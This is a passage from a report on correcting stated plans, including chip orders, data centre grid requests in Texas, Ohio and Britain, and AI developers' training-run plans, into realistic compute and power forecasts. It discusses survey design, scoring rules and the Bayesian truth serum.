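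If Terwiesch and colleagues are right about retaliation, buyers treated like this will protect themselves next time by ordering from several sellers at once. They measured only a small effect, but they studied a chip maker that had only one possible supplier for each tool. A computer company that can choose among hundreds of brokers can retaliate or protect itself much more easily.

### Reading an order as a plan

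These changes affect how a forecaster should score chip orders. When most orders were soft, the share that became purchases indicated how serious buyers were. Under take-or-pay contracts, buyers pay for nearly every order, so the conversion rate will approach 100% and no longer show how much they need the chips. A developer that ordered too many chips will still receive them, and may rent them out, store them or use them for work it would not otherwise have paid for. Its realisation ratio would then be 1 for purchases but far lower for its own training compute.

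Even large preliminary agreements are not firm commitments. La Opinión reports that OpenAI signed preliminary deals with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its data centre programme, in volumes that would grow enormously towards 2029. These deals should be counted separately from Micron's prepaid contracts, because they would cost almost nothing to drop, while the prepaid contracts would cost billions.

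A government that surveys developers can avoid part of the problem by asking how many chips each developer expects to have running by a given date, as well as how many it has on order and on what terms. A large gap between the two is not necessarily dishonest, but it shows how far the orders overstate what the developer expects to use. The answers should be more truthful than the orders, since a survey doesn't allocate chips. That advantage would disappear if officials began using the answers to decide who gets scarce chips. Electricity companies, which do allocate scarce grid connections, have already had to start asking for deposits.

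## Electricity requests for data centres

A data centre can't run its chips without a grid connection, and a developer usually has to request the connection years before it needs the power. Each request names a site, a size in megawatts (MW) and a starting date, so it is a stated plan. Requests are easier to check than training runs, because a grid operator can measure how much power a site draws.

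By April 2026, developers in Texas had asked for 445.8 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections for large sites, most of them data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The grid that serves most of the state had never carried more than 85.5 GW.

| Stage of the request, April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to the grid operator | 321.0 |
| Under review by the grid operator | 93.7 |
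| Met the planning requirements | 22.0 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Only 1.3% of the total was running. This is not a conversion rate, because some requests have start dates as late as 2033.

### Why developers ask for more than they use

*Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues at the consultancy DNV and the Texas grid operator, cites developers who say that planning and permitting a data centre in Texas takes four to six years, and construction another 18 to 30 months. A developer therefore has to choose a size before it knows who will rent the building or which chips will go in it. If it requests too little power, it may have to apply again and wait behind newer projects. Requesting too much has traditionally cost almost nothing. Where grid capacity is scarce, developers also have the same reason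 to pad their requests as buyers of scarce chips do.

Finished data centres rarely draw all the power their operators requested, because the connection has to cover every server and cooling unit running at full power, and because tenants fill the halls gradually. Rosenberg and colleagues studied meter readings from 54 Texas sites and found that the average draw was 20% of the approved amount over the first 1,000 days, rising to 30% by 2,000 days. Their data include cryptocurrency mines, which often switch off when power is expensive, so AI data centres may run closer to their limits.

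Some applicants have no tenant. Applying costs them little, and an approved connection can greatly raise the sale price of their land.

### One project in several queues

Suppose a developer needs one 500 MW site and doesn't know which utility can connect it soonest, so it applies to four and builds where it gets the best answer. The four utilities together record 2,000 MW of demand, and 500 MW gets built. The conversion rate is 25%, although the developer did what it had planned. If a second developer competing for the same tenant also applies in four places, the utilities record 4,000 MW of demand for the same 500 MW.

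A national forecaster who adds up these queues will greatly overestimate new demand. But the 25% is not evidence that AI companies abandon three-quarters of their building plans.

Utilities have begun to ask about duplicate requests. AEP Texas requires applicants to disclose overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, now asks developers about "substantially similar" requests (ERCOT, 2026). These disclosures can reveal duplicates filed by one developer, but not requests from two developers who each hope to sign the same tenant. To check for those, ERCOT requires some developers to confirm that they have a customer for the power. It may also ask to see a binding contract, which a tenant is unlikely to sign with two developers for one data centre.

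### AEP Ohio puts a price on asking

The best-documented experiment with charging for requests comes from AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility. It stopped connecting new data centres in 2023 because it could not keep up with the applications. Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that by summer 2025 it had 50 interested customers asking for a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand. The combined demand of AEP Ohio's existing customers peaks at between 8 and 10.5 GW.

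In July 2025 the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, ordered the utility to create a separate tariff for data centres and to lift its moratorium (PUCO (2025) gives the history of the case). The tariff applies to sites above 25 MW. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* sets out its main terms:

- a contract of 12 years, with a four-year period in which the minimum charges step up
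- an exit penalty equal to three years of payments
- collateral worth half of the minimum charges, unless the customer's credit is very good

The customer also pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity. A data centre that contracts for 100 MW therefore pays for at least 85 MW, even if it never draws more than 50 MW. A customer that needs 85 MW can contract for 100 MW at no extra charge, but one that needs only 50 MW would pay for 70% more capacity than it uses.

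Customers had 45 days to submit a formal request and pay a one-time fee for an engineering study. AEP Ohio then studied the requests together and offered contracts.

| Stage | Capacity (MW) | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | over 30,000 | – |
| Formal requests, 36 sites | 13,022.7 | about 43% |
| Signed contracts | 5,642 | 43% |

The remaining 5,642 MW was less than a fifth of the original amount. AEP Ohio had already signed data centre contracts for another 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, and these make up most of its 17,861 MW total. Comparing the two groups of customers should be useful by the mid-2030s, because the tariff was a strong test of seriousness and the earlier customers probably faced a weaker one.

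### Were the missing 24 GW speculative?

In a press release, AEP Ohio described the projects that did not sign as "more speculative or uncertain". Its director of economic development told Tomich that the rules are meant to separate "tire kickers" from real projects. Interest fell each time developers had to pay or promise more, which fits this account.

But serious developers could also have dropped out. Some had waited up to two years under the moratorium and may have found power in another state. Others may have paid for the study and then disliked the date or the price that AEP Ohio offered. Technology companies had argued for shorter contracts and a more flexible build-up, so some of them may well have declined the terms the regulator chose. A developer that had applied in four places would also have dropped its Ohio request once another utility accepted it.

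The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the starting figure of 30 GW. Its president said this was "always AEP's speculative claim to the media" and never a forecast used for planning, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. If he is right, the tariff can't have cut AEP's forecast from 30 GW. The association also claimed that the later figure of 13 GW was at least 3.3 GW too high, as summarised in Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Days afterwards, AEP Ohio reported 5.6 GW of signed contracts. If both sides meant the same 13 GW, requests exceeded contracts by 7.4 GW, more than twice the minimum of 3.3 GW that the manufacturers had alleged.

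Both sides have an interest in the number. The utility wants a tougher tariff and new power lines, so it benefits from a large number. The manufacturers pay part of the cost of those lines and are challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. Their energy group had joined Microsoft, Google and Amazon in a rival settlement in 2024.

These explanations lead to different forecasts, and someone with a list of the 50 customers could test them.

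| Why a request disappeared | What a later check would find | What a national forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
| No tenant or no money | no data centre anywhere | leave it out |
| Terms drove the project away | a data centre in another place, probably later | count it there |
| One of several applications | a data centre at one of the other sites | count it once |
| Utility overstated its interest | no application behind the figure | ignore the first figure |

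AEP Ohio's public totals don't include such a list, so they don't show how much of the fall belongs in each row. The fall from 13 GW to 5.6 GW is more informative, because every developer in the 13 GW had paid something and named a site, yet more than half of that capacity dropped out when the developers saw a contract. A forecaster who has only a utility's list of paid study requests could use the 43% that remained as a rough starting point, though it comes from one utility and one round of applications. Even the signed contracts are still plans, for sites that AEP Ohio expects to be in service by 2030.

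### How Texas cut 100 MW to 27.6 MW

ERCOT tried to correct requests without charging for them, by measuring how earlier ones had turned out. A 2023 state law had made the problem worse by requiring planners to consider demand from customers who had not signed a connection agreement. ERCOT had to accept a letter from an officer of the local utility vouching for the demand. These letters are weak evidence of a developer's intentions because the signer works for the utility.

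Officer letters covered 92 projects due by 2030 in the 2024 survey of utilities and 281 in the 2025 survey, according to *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), a presentation to ERCOT's board. Some of the increase came from better coverage, because 17 utilities answered in 2025 and only seven in 2024. Between the two surveys, the utilities' forecast of data centre demand in 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78.0 GW.

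ERCOT adjusted the utilities' figures by delaying every new large project by 180 days, reducing each data centre to 49.8% of its requested size, and reducing anything supported only by an officer letter to 55.4%. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) gives the example of a 100 MW data centre with a letter but no contract, which counted as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW.

The 49.8% is the share of requested power that finished data centres used. ERCOT calculated it from data centres due between 2022 and 2024. The underlying numbers seem to be those in Butler (2025), *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, where data centres with 2,805 MW of approved capacity had drawn at most 1,397 MW by February 2025. (The slide gives 50.2%, which is the unused share.) The sample leaves out areas whose utilities have stayed out of the state's competitive retail market, including Austin and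 San Antonio. It is also small, and ERCOT applied the result to a forecast about 28 times as large. Some of the buildings were new and still filling up. For both reasons, the factor could be too low for a 2030 data centre full of AI chips.

The 55.4% is harder to interpret. It is the share of load from officer-letter projects due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025. ERCOT treated the other 44.6% as if it would never arrive, although some of it was probably just late. ERCOT had found that new large projects started about 220 days late on average, and delays alone could produce a figure close to 55.4%. If no projects were cancelled, due dates were spread evenly over 2024, and every project was exactly 220 days late, the projects due up to 23 July would have started by the end of February 2025. That is 56% of them, compared with 49% by the start of February.

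Delay alone could therefore account for nearly all of the shortfall. The actual mix of late and cancelled projects is unknown, and the average of 220 days presumably leaves out projects that had not started. Still, ERCOT's method probably counted lateness twice, once in the 55.4% and again in the 180 days. Most of the late projects should have started by 2030, so the right factor for a forecast of that year might be well above 55.4%.

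### The same request in four forecasts

In June 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, let ERCOT use a different version of the rules for planning power lines, which removed the 180-day delay and counted projects with signed contracts in full. ERCOT was also using a harsher version to forecast income from the fee that funds its operations. The table applies each version to a 100 MW data centre, assuming that the cuts for the fee forecast multiply in the same way.

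| Forecast | With a signed contract | With an officer letter only | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported by utilities | 100 | 100 | none |
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast, April 2025 | 49.8 | 27.6 | 180 days |
| For planning power lines, June 2025 | 100 | 27.6 | none |
| For ERCOT's fee income (energy, not peak demand) | 49.8 | 10.0 | 365 days |

The differences make sense given the consequences of a mistake. If ERCOT expects too much fee income, its budget falls short, so it chose a cautious figure. If it builds too few power lines, a customer with a contract can't get the power it was promised. Dropping the delay also removes the double counting from the planning forecast, whether or not ERCOT intended that. A power line takes years to build and is used for decades, so a difference of half a year matters little for planning.

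Utility Dive reported that the adjustments cut the forecast peak for 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW. The same article mentions an estimate of 120 GW by the firm Ascend, which used ERCOT's 55.4% as its success rate. Ascend's estimate is therefore not independent evidence for that rate.

Even the adjusted figures look high so far. According to Texas RE (2026), which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, the April 2025 forecast included 7.6 GW of new large projects by summer 2026, after the cuts. In April 2026, all the large sites that ERCOT observed running drew 5.9 GW, including those that had started before the forecast. The comparison is rough because the two counts don't cover exactly the same kinds of customer and some projects had a few more months to start. Still, it suggests that ERCOT's corrections were too small, at least for the first year, even though they probably counted lateness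 twice. This is possibly because more projects fell behind as the number of applications grew.

### 367,790 MW by 2032

ERCOT's next forecast, published in preliminary form in April 2026, was much larger. It put peak demand at 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*, data centres accounted for over 235,000 MW of the 2032 total. A new state law, Senate Bill 6, had required ERCOT to include what the utilities reported.

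On the day ERCOT released its forecast, it said that the figure was "not a prediction of what will be built", and its general counsel told the regulator that ERCOT had concerns about using it for planning. Even the first year of the forecast was implausible, with 112,000 MW for 2026, while ERCOT's separate estimate for that summer was between 90,500 and 98,000 MW, as Utility Dive reported. The regulator's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, wanted "to refine this number into something that's more usable", according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*.

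Demand did grow that summer. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks were above the 2023 record for six weeks from late July. But 112,000 MW would have been 31% above that record.

Rosenberg and colleagues finished a study of the same grid two months before the forecast came out. They checked 40 of the 244 requests in the utilities' log against permits, satellite images, press reports and interviews with developers, and concluded that these 40 included most of the viable projects. They expected data centres to make up 9.2% of peak demand in 2035, while the preliminary forecast put the share at 64% in 2032. Crypto mines tend to switch off in peak hours, which explains a little of the difference. Most of it must come from basing the forecast on requests and the study on checked projects.

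### A measured success rate, and why the regulator passed it over

The rules allowed ERCOT to ask for an adjustment based on "actual historical realization rates" or other credible evidence, as quoted by Texas Scorecard. In May 2026 ERCOT offered the regulator two methods, described in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

ERCOT updated its realisation ratio by checking which data centres and crypto mines had started on time. It looked at those that utilities had listed in the 2025 survey and that were due to start by 1 March 2026, using grid readings and satellite data, according to its *System Operations Update* (2026). Nobody made such a comparison between plans and outcomes for the American survey of AI developers. The ratio is a limited guide to 2032, because the projects in the sample were at most about a year from their starting dates when the utilities listed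 them. Projects with several more years in which to fail would probably have a lower ratio. However, the ratio also leaves out projects that missed the March date but would still open later.

The other method counted only projects that had advanced far enough in a new process called Batch Zero, without using the past record. In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies all sufficiently advanced projects of 75 MW or more together, instead of one at a time, and sorts them into base load (fully studied projects that keep their whole allocation), studied load (projects whose allocation depends on what the grid can carry) and projects that must wait for a later batch.

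ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and on 18 June the regulator agreed. ERCOT (2026) reports that commissioners wanted planning to rest on "actual numbers" from a process the industry had examined closely. Unlike a percentage, Batch Zero should also produce a list of power lines to build.

This change was of doubtful value for forecasting. Entry requirements test whether a developer is serious when it applies, but not how late the building will be or how much of its connection it will use. If ERCOT counts each base-load data centre at its full requested size, and new data centres behave like those in the 49.8% sample, its forecast for those sites will still be about twice as high as it should be. It would have been better to use Batch Zero to choose the projects and the past record to set the amounts.

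The entry requirements also let in more load than ERCOT had expected. In June it thought somewhat over 100 GW would qualify as base or studied load. By 28 July about 205 GW was eligible, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), and base load alone was apparently about 65 GW, eleven times what was running in April. Another 294 GW or so stayed out, mostly because 315 projects had no qualifying study. A single deadline gives every developer a reason to apply in time, and many did so with unfinished paperwork. ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers had to submit and found only about 18% acceptable at the first attempt.

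On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify every data centre before letting it advance. Developers previously only had to attest to their claims, but ERCOT has been asking for evidence such as purchase orders for equipment, contracts with builders and proof of a customer. It gave projects a conditional classification on 3 September, and those that fail verification or don't reply will lose their place. ERCOT's report is due on 10 December 2026. The adjusted forecast is on hold until the result is known, so the regulator still has no agreed replacement for the 367,790 MW figure.

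### Britain's queue

Great Britain has a similar problem on a smaller grid. According to Ofgem, the energy regulator, requests to connect new demand grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 140 data centre projects accounted for roughly 50 GW of that, more than the country's peak demand of about 45 GW.

Ofgem has proposed commitment fees, which would make it expensive to hold a place in the queue without building. As with cancellation charges on chip orders, the effect depends on the size of the fee. At a hypothetical £10,000 per MW, a 500 MW project would pay £5 million, which a landowner with no tenant might not be able to raise. A large technology company planning to spend billions on the site could easily pay the fee at four sites to keep its options open. A fee of that size would remove the weakest applicants but leave many duplicate requests. Ohio's tariff deters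 duplicates better, because a company that signed in four places would owe either 12 years of minimum payments or the exit penalty in each.

### Announced and built

In the United States, operating data centre capacity rose by 13.1 GW between August 2024 and July 2025, while capacity under construction or in planning rose by 113.1 GW, according to the industry database that Rosenberg and colleagues used. Their percentages imply a total of about 180 GW under construction or in planning by July 2025, which would take nearly 14 years to complete at that year's rate of building. Builders will probably speed up, but a forecaster who takes the announced dates literally is assuming that they will build several times faster within a few years.

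Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimated early in 2026 that 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity due to open that year would be late or cancelled. A full count won't be possible until 2027, but data from Texas allow a partial check. When ERCOT stopped approving new data centres in August, 17 large data centres and crypto mines had completed every step except that approval. Their combined demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years. The regulator is not due to discuss the verification report until 17 December, so few of the 17 are likely to start in 2026.

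That supports Sightline's range, though partly by luck, since the governor's order came months after the estimate. It also shows why "late or cancelled" is too broad a category for forecasting compute. The 17 sites are late, and most will probably open in 2027 if they pass verification. An AI developer that was counting on one of them would have to rent chips elsewhere or postpone a training run by some months, whereas a cancelled site could delay it by years.

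## Turning stated plans into a forecast

ERCOT cut a requested 100 MW to 27.6 MW by multiplying it by one factor for projects that never open and another for power that finished data centres never use. The same method works for training compute, with one more factor for runs that finish late. To forecast how much compute developers will have put into finished runs by a given date, add up their plans like this:

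expected compute by a date = sum over all plans of (conversion rate × chance of being on time × planned size × realisation ratio)

Forecasters should estimate the chance of being on time only from past runs that developers carried out, and the realisation ratio only from runs that finished on time. Otherwise they count the same failure twice, as ERCOT probably did with late projects.

### Five developers and 10^27 FLOP

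Suppose that in January five developers each plan to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP by the end of June. The government surveying them has a record of eight earlier plans. Developers carried out six of these, finished three of the six on time, and used on average 80% of the planned compute in those three.

Six of the eight plans were carried out, or 75%, but eight plans are too few for a reliable estimate. A common remedy is to start from a cautious assumption and update it with the data. A Beta(2,2) prior works like adding four imaginary plans to the record, two carried out and two abandoned, so the estimated conversion rate becomes (6 + 2) ÷ (8 + 4), or 0.67. The prior matters less as the record grows, so 60 out of 80 would give 0.74.

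Each developer's plan then contributes 0.67 × 0.5 × 10^27 × 0.8, or 0.27 × 10^27 FLOP, to the forecast. The total for all five developers is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about a quarter of the 5 × 10^27 they stated.

The short record makes the forecast uncertain. With this prior, the 95% interval for the conversion rate runs from 0.39 to 0.89, which alone would put the forecast between 0.8 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^27.

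A regulator may care more about whether any single run passes 10^27. The average ratio of 0.8 isn't enough to estimate that, because a run of average size would fall short. If a quarter of on-time runs reach their full planned size, each developer has a 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 8%, chance of passing the threshold by June, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 35%.

### Few developers and shared shocks

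The total of 1.3 × 10^27 is an average over widely different outcomes. Each of the five developers has a one-in-three chance of finishing on time. The table gives the chance of each outcome in two cases. In the first, the developers succeed or fail independently. In the second, a common shock stops all five a quarter of the time, and each developer has a 44% chance of finishing on time otherwise, which keeps the average the same.

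| Runs finished on time | Compute (10^27 FLOP) | Independent | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.4% | 1% |

The common shock more than doubles the chance that no run finishes on time. It also raises the chance that three or more runs finish on time from 21% to 30%, because the developers' chances are above their average when the shock doesn't happen.

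Surveying more companies would remove only part of the error. With 50 developers, the typical error (one standard deviation) falls from 63% of the forecast to 20% if the developers are independent of one another, but only from 82% to 61% with the common shock.

Several developers turned away from very large pre-training runs at about the same time, as Transformer described. One company's results can also change its rivals' plans. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any other model at the time, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

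The one-in-four chance of a shock in the example is a guess, and a real forecaster would have to guess too. If such shocks come once every four years on average, three years of survey data could easily contain none, and the developers would look independent of one another.

### Plans that are still open

The formula uses the number of past runs that finished, but some past plans will still be open when the forecaster runs the calculation. A survival model handles this by calculating, for each period, the share of plans open at its start that finished during it. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here are 24 invented plans, grouped by time since the planned date.

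| Period | Open at the start | Finished | Cancelled | Still open today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the planned date | 24 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 3 months after | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 months after | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column counts plans that the forecaster can't yet follow into the next period. By the planned date, 33% of plans had finished and 50% were still open. Of the ten open plans that the forecaster could follow further, three finished within three months. Applying that 30% rate to all the open plans, another 15% of the original plans should finish in that time, bringing the total to 48%. Repeating the calculation for the next three months brings the total to 56%, with 15% still open.

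Treating the open plans as failures would have given 50%, and leaving them out 67%.

For the five developers above, with the same realisation ratio, the model forecasts 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of June, 1.9 × 10^27 by September and 2.2 × 10^27 by December. It also gives a run that is already three months late a 25% chance of finishing in the next three months. Because the record is small, that estimate rests on only four plans and is close to worthless.

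Nobody appears to have published a survival model for training runs, but the data for data centres are getting good enough to build one. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to record how long major American sites take to reach 1 GW after construction starts. Its dates are the earliest at which a site is expected to have reached each size, so they will tend to understate delays. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, gives earliest, median and latest opening dates based on 138 projects. It found that building had become five months faster "for projects that break ground". That figure excludes projects that never break ground, so a forecast that uses it also needs an estimate of the share of planned projects that do.

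### When the bias drifts

A fixed correction assumes that next year's errors will resemble last year's. The Australian Bureau of Statistics dropped its corrected forecast after the end of a mining boom broke that assumption. A regression lets the correction depend on circumstances. An invented version for training runs might be:

realisation ratio = 0.8 − 0.1 × (months by which chip deliveries have slipped since the survey)

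If deliveries slip by two months, the forecaster can lower a planned 10^27 to 0.6 × 10^27 without asking the developers anything.

Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, built a fuller model of this kind for households. It separates three reasons why people don't do what they said they would: they overstate their intentions, their circumstances change after the survey, and intentions don't always lead to action. Sun and Morwitz fitted the model to a calibration sample of households whose answers and later purchases were both known, 2,000 for cars and 3,315 for personal computers. They then predicted the purchases of other households surveyed a year later.

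The table adds up their results for all the households in each later survey. The comparison models are an older model by Morrison (1979) and a version fitted only to stated intentions, not purchase records.

| | Cars | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Households surveyed | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| Said they would buy within a year | 95 | 250 |
| Bought | 51 | 136 |
| Morrison's prediction | 152 | 138 |
| Prediction without purchase records | 63 | 165 |
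| Sun and Morwitz's prediction | 54 | 142 |

The new model was by far the best at predicting car purchases. For computers, its forecast of total purchases was slightly worse than Morrison's, but Morrison's was accurate partly by luck, because it predicted too few purchases by people who planned to buy and too many by people who didn't. The new model's main advantage is in predicting which households will buy. That would help a regulator who wants to know about one developer more than a forecaster who wants the total.

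In both surveys, people bought much less than they had said they would. The Census Bureau found the opposite in 1964, when households underestimated their car buying. A forecaster can't assume that a bias in one survey will run in the same direction in another.

Households that bought a car or moved after the survey were slightly less likely to buy a computer, but Sun and Morwitz could account for these events only because later surveys recorded them. A forecaster working in advance has to predict such events too, so a regression on chip deliveries needs an accurate forecast of those deliveries. Sun and Morwitz's model also applies one year's link between intentions and purchases to the next year, so its forecast would be wrong if that link had changed.

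Sun and Morwitz also tried their model without a calibration sample, which a government surveying AI developers for the first time would not have. They assumed a correlation of 0.53, the average from the psychology literature, and the model did better than the version fitted only to intentions. They acknowledge that this test is weak, since they also tried 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92 and reported 0.53 because it predicted best, which they could know only from the purchase data.

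They recommend using a pilot study or a closely related product as a substitute. For frontier training runs, the closest substitute is probably the same companies' smaller runs, which finish sooner and are more numerous. Even so, the car model estimated the effects of about ten household characteristics using data from 2,000 households. A record of eight training runs is enough to estimate one adjustable factor at most.

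### Probabilities, ranges and conditions

Stated plans need less correction when the survey asks better questions. Juster's experiment and Manski's analysis both favoured asking people how likely they are to do something rather than whether they plan to do it. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) reached the same view from product surveys in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*. They also found that stated intentions predict best when combined with other facts about the respondent. All of this evidence comes from consumers, and nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of question among AI developers.

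A survey could ask for the chance of finishing a training run above each of several sizes by 30 June. A developer might answer 95% for 10^26, 70% for 3 × 10^26 and 30% for 10^27. These answers would replace the guess in the example above about how many runs reach their full size.

A survey can also ask developers for ranges. The developer names one size that the outcome has only a 10% chance of falling below and another that it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If its ranges are honest and well judged, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside them. Checking this takes many ranges. After 20, a good respondent should have about 16 outcomes inside its ranges, and one whose ranges catch only 60% of outcomes should have about 12, but chance could still occasionally produce a gap that large.

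Conditional questions let a forecaster account for a common shock. Suppose all five developers depend on the same new chip. Asked for a plain probability of success, each says 33%, and the forecaster can't see that their outcomes are linked. Asked about each case separately, each says 44% if the chip ships by March and zero if it doesn't. The forecaster can then estimate the probability that the chip ships by March, here 75%, and calculate a 29% chance that no developer succeeds, as in the table, instead of 13%.

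Chip deliveries, grid connections, safety tests and the results of smaller runs have upset plans before, so they are the conditions worth naming in a survey question. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said that developers want experiments to show that their methods are right before they commit to a long pre-training run. If so, companies already think about large runs in conditional terms and could answer conditional questions without much extra work. No trial has shown that they would answer them well.

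### The same companies every quarter, in private

Repeatedly surveying the same developers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's quarterly filings would have done, provides plans and outcomes for calibrating forecasts. It also records changes to those plans, which the survival model can use. With so few developers, collecting enough outcomes takes years, and by then the companies may be training models differently.

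AI developers can't impress investors with confidential answers, but nobody has compared their private and public answers about the same training runs. Confidentiality would probably still leave a good deal of error, as it does in Australian businesses' confidential answers.

With five respondents, even a published total reveals a lot about their plans. A developer that plans 10^27 FLOP and sees a total of 3 × 10^27 can work out that its four rivals plan a combined 2 × 10^27. Officials could instead publish a corrected probability, such as the chance that any run passes a threshold by June.

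### Scoring rules

Governments could also reward accuracy. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into points or money. The rule is proper if respondents expect the most points when they state what they really believe. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give the quadratic rule as an example. If a respondent states a probability y, the score is:

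2y − y² if the event happens, and 1 − y² if it doesn't

Suppose a developer privately thinks a run has a 60% chance of starting. If it says 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.76. If it says 90%, its expected score falls to 0.67. The loss is always the square of the difference between the stated and private probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

The squared penalty is too small to deter a respondent who has other strong reasons to exaggerate. At $1 million per point, overstating by 30 percentage points costs the developer $90,000, far less than the value of a larger chip allocation or a higher share price. A scoring rule can persuade a company to think harder about its answer, but confidentiality has to remove any strong motive to mislead first, because the scoring rule can't outweigh it.

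Unlike a weather forecaster, the developer controls the outcome. It can always get a perfect score by forecasting a zero chance of starting a run by the deadline and then not starting it. If the payments for accuracy are small, no company would cancel a valuable project to earn them, but it might delay a marginal one until the quarter after the deadline.

### Truth serum with five respondents

Scoring rules need an outcome to score against, and some useful questions don't have one. Officials might ask whether a company privately expects to miss its public release date. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum for questions of this kind. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted:

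points for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 30% of respondents say yes and everyone had predicted 20%, a yes earns ln(1.5), or 0.41, and a no earns ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people who hold a view tending to think it more common than other people do. The group as a whole therefore tends to underestimate how many share a respondent's real view, so the honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

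This can fail badly with few respondents. Witkowski and Parkes consider a case with a 70% chance that 80% of people would truthfully say yes, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. They calculate the expected score of someone whose true answer is yes if everyone else is honest.

| Respondents | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.30 |
| A very large number | 0.19 | −0.24 |

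With three respondents, a developer does better by lying. The number of respondents needed to make honesty the better strategy depends on what they believe, which the surveyor doesn't know, so officials could not tell whether five developers were enough.

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works with three or more respondents. It takes another respondent's prediction, moves it up if you said yes or down if you said no, and uses the quadratic rule to score the result against a third respondent's answer. In the same example, an honest yes has an expected score of 0.79 and a false no has 0.66. But the method handles only yes-or-no questions, and it assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, expect each other to be honest, and care only about the payment. The last assumption fits competing AI companies least well.

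In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method on ordinary people in several studies, mostly by asking what they recognised. Respondents became more truthful when they saw what honesty earned them. A later large experiment with coin flips and dice also supported the method.

Two later registered reports, whose researchers fixed their methods in advance, conflict with the earlier results. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), repeated an earlier successful experiment and found no significant difference between people paid by the method and people paid a flat fee.

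*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) tested the bonus method by asking 877 people whether they agreed with statements that most would be embarrassed to endorse. If the method worked, people under it should have agreed more often, but they agreed less often. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that it was real, did not significantly help. The largest bonus was £1, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of much larger payments, but it gives no good reason to base a survey of developers on this method. Nobody has tried the method on companies' training plans.

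### Checking answers against chips, clouds and building sites

Outside data can catch some wrong answers without any incentive scheme. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, and an official could compare each developer's plan with that figure. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, so the five runs in the example need about 1.6 million between them. At the end of 2025, an OpenAI plan for a single 90-day run of 10^28 FLOP would have failed this check, because the run needs 3.2 million H100s and the top of Epoch AI's range for the company was 2.19 million.

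Stated compute plans are becoming more feasible as chip supply grows. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips reached about 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Forecasters can use chip data to rule out infeasible plans, but not to confirm that developers will carry out the rest.

Cloud companies could provide a more precise check on developers' stated plans. If a developer reports reserving 100,000 chips for the spring and its cloud provider reports 60,000, the difference needs an explanation. However, the provider has its own reasons to distort its answer, and this check has no track record because MIRI's proposal that cloud companies report on their customers never became law.

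Building sites are the most visible part of a compute plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that permits and company publications can't be relied on alone, and recommends independently checking them against satellite images. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data centre project, so its view is not independent of Epoch AI's. The images also cover companies that would not answer a Western survey. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world.

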